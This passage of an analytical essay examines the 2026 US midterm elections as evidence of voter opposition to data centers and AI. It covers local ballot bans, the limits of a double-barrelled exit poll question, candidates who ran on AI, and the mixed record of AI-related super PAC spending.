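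In Ohio, voters banned data centers in Urbana with 76% of the vote, in Hubbard with 77%, and in Upper Sandusky with nearly 77%. About 80% of Wilmington's voters rejected each of four zoning changes. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

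Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data center development. These voters are not a national sample, since more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, where residents were already angry enough to organise. But an NBC News exit poll on the same day found that 76% of voters nationwide would oppose a new data center in their community, so the places that held these votes may not have been unusual.

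Piqua, Ohio, is the best evidence that voters care enough about data centers to remove officials over them. Residents voted two to one to ban data centers, and they also recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a Meta project a year earlier.

In the Midwest the most common restriction was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Nine Ohio communities copied theirs from a constitutional amendment that the group Conserve Ohio wants to put to a statewide vote in 2027. A 25-megawatt cap keeps out the largest campuses but still allows a site that could train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare federal bills, 25 megawatts would supply about 18,000 H100 chips, which could reach 10²⁵ operations in 16 days. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their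 largest projects face delays.

Existing data centers lose little from these votes and may gain. State law often protects projects that already have final approval, and National Law Review advises developers that finished and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build. Their owners could be bootleggers in Yandle's sense, though none has publicly supported a local ban. Companies that still need sites may find it harder to build abroad, because days after the election Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers overseas, according to Talking Points Memo.

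### The 56% exit poll

NBC's exit poll asked voters how important AI and data centers were in their votes for Congress. Twenty-three percent called them a "crucial" factor and another 33% a "major" one, for the widely quoted total of 56%. Reporters soon began presenting these figures as if the question had been about data centers alone, as in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* and the subheading of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

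Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled question because it asks about two things but accepts only one answer. A retiree worried about her electricity bill could truthfully answer "major", and so could a programmer who fears superintelligence or an illustrator who has lost work to image generators. The poll therefore cannot show how many of the 56% were thinking of data centers and how many of AI. It also doesn't show which way the issue moved votes, since someone who voted Republican to keep data centers coming would have called it a major factor too.

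If 76% of voters in NBC's sample opposed a local data center and 56% called the combined issue of AI and data centers crucial or major, at least 32% did both. Some of those voters may have been voting on AI and jobs rather than data centers. NBC could have separated the two issues by asking half the sample about each.

Voters who call data centers a major issue may still care more about other issues. CBS found that data centers were not the most crucial issue, and Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' top concerns. *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory* (Corbett, 2026) reports that 41% of swing voters surveyed by the polling firm Data for Progress said they thought most about the economy, jobs and the cost of living when choosing a candidate. Voters in Maine, Michigan and Texas also supported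 a pause on building AI data centers but ranked the economy and government corruption as more important.

Other evidence suggests that data centers accounted for the larger part of the 56%, though the two issues are connected. The Talking Points Memo article describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% utility costs and 13% distrust of AI or the industry. Angela Huffman, who helped organise opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI in general. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centers, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that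 data centers represent both people's fear of losing their jobs to AI and energy prices.

The distinction between opposing a local data center and opposing AI development matters most among Republicans. In CNBC's October poll, most MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue, yet only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home and 40% would oppose one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). A candidate who attacks a local project can therefore appeal to some Trump voters who would reject a pause on AI.

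### Did the issue change anyone's vote?

Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed data centers but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue evidently mattered less than party to many voters.

In the August survey, 48% of data center opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposition and vote choice remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This makes it more plausible that opposition affects votes, but people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centers because he praised them.

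An exit poll that Hart Research conducted for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign against data centers, and the advantage doesn't show how many people voted on the issue.

Ohio's Senate race was the most prominent test of data centers as a campaign issue. Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Republican strategists had warned earlier in the year that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck. But Democrats won at least 259 House seats that year, so Brown might have won without it.

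In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, both Republicans, turned against the data center industry late and still lost to Democrats. Abbott had paused data center approvals, but Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Gina Hinojosa, who beat him, promised a real moratorium. If she keeps that promise, it could matter a great deal for compute, because about a quarter of the American data center capacity due by 2030 is in Texas, according to an estimate Reuters cited.

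### Candidates who ran on AI itself

Among the candidates, William Lawrence most clearly combined the local and national issues. He won Michigan's seventh district, which includes Howell Township, after building his campaign around opposition to local data centers and calling for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. A Republican had won the seat in 2024. Calling for a pause did not prevent Lawrence from winning a competitive district, but it may not have won him any votes, since people who only wanted to stop a local project also had good reason to choose him.

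Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's open Senate seat, had a more detailed AI platform. He wants a ban on superintelligence, an independent safety agency, and mandatory reporting of security breaches. But Popular Information's *Pretend I’m on the ballot* (2026) names him among the winners who made Trump's corruption a central issue, and Michigan voters told Data for Progress that they cared most about the economy. He will have six years in the Senate to work on AI, whether or not voters chose him for it.

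Scott Wiener's record on SB 1047 did not stop him from winning a House seat in San Francisco, even though the city is full of AI companies. But a Democrat was never likely to lose to a Republican there, so his election is weak evidence of how voters in Ohio would respond to the same record.

These three will give Congress more members who know and care about AI. Senators from competitive states who are deciding whether to risk supporting a compute cap will learn less from their campaigns, because none of them ran mainly on that issue.

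### What the super PACs bought

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal rules in place of state AI laws, and its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and its total had passed $140 million by April 2026, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026).

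In the spring, Leading the Future celebrated primary victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. In the general election, dozens of its candidates won, but most of those in competitive races lost, and it had spent most of its money on likely winners, according to WIRED reporting relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. South Carolina's Republican senator lost with 46.5% of the vote despite over $2 million in support from the network. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, whose March primary win was among those it had celebrated, and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost, after each had over $500,000 in support from it.

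Win rates prove very little about a super PAC's influence. One that backs 45 safe candidates and five in close races can lose all five and still claim a 90% success rate. Losses are also hard to interpret, because Republicans were losing close races everywhere in 2026, with or without AI money. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million each against Flint and Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. Both lost, but Flint might have lost anyway. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing close races that received it with similar ones that did not. Even then, a win might not reflect voters' views on AI, because super PACs can run advertisements about immigration or health care.

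Elon Musk's spending is even harder to interpret. He put $474 million into the midterms, according to Mother Jones, but the money went to Republicans and conservative groups in general as well as to pro-AI candidates.

The money may have had more influence on politicians than on voters. Leading the Future pledged millions to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, although the RAISE Act, which he sponsored, did not limit compute. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking any position on AI safety. A legislator considering a training cap, which would cost the companies far more, could expect a bigger opposing campaign. November's defeats make that threat look weaker, and in September Brockman had already backed out of giving the network another $25 million.

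### Allies on opposite sides in North Carolina

Public First, the network led by Brad Carson, pledged $50 million for candidates of either party who support AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's parent group. In its best-known contest, Public First was on the opposite side from Sanders, whose construction moratorium Carson has called "Plan B".

Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, a county commissioner, in the March Democratic primary for North Carolina's fourth district, around Durham and Chapel Hill. One of Public First's super PACs spent about $1.6 million to support the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI. Foushee won by about one percentage point.

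The margin was so small that the super PAC's money may have decided the race, but so might almost any other factor. The choice of candidates is more informative about a possible coalition than the result. The district is safely Democratic, so the winner was always going to be open to regulating AI. Even so, Carson's network preferred an incumbent already working on AI policy, while Sanders preferred a challenger from the party's left. Anthropic's donation also made it easy for Sanders's supporters to dismiss Public First as another arm of the industry.

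A training cap would need both camps, because Sanders has the largest following of any pause supporter in Congress and Carson's network has money and a message aimed at both parties. In a general election, they could have backed the same Democrat against a Republican. In the primary, they backed different Democrats and spent money and effort against each other.
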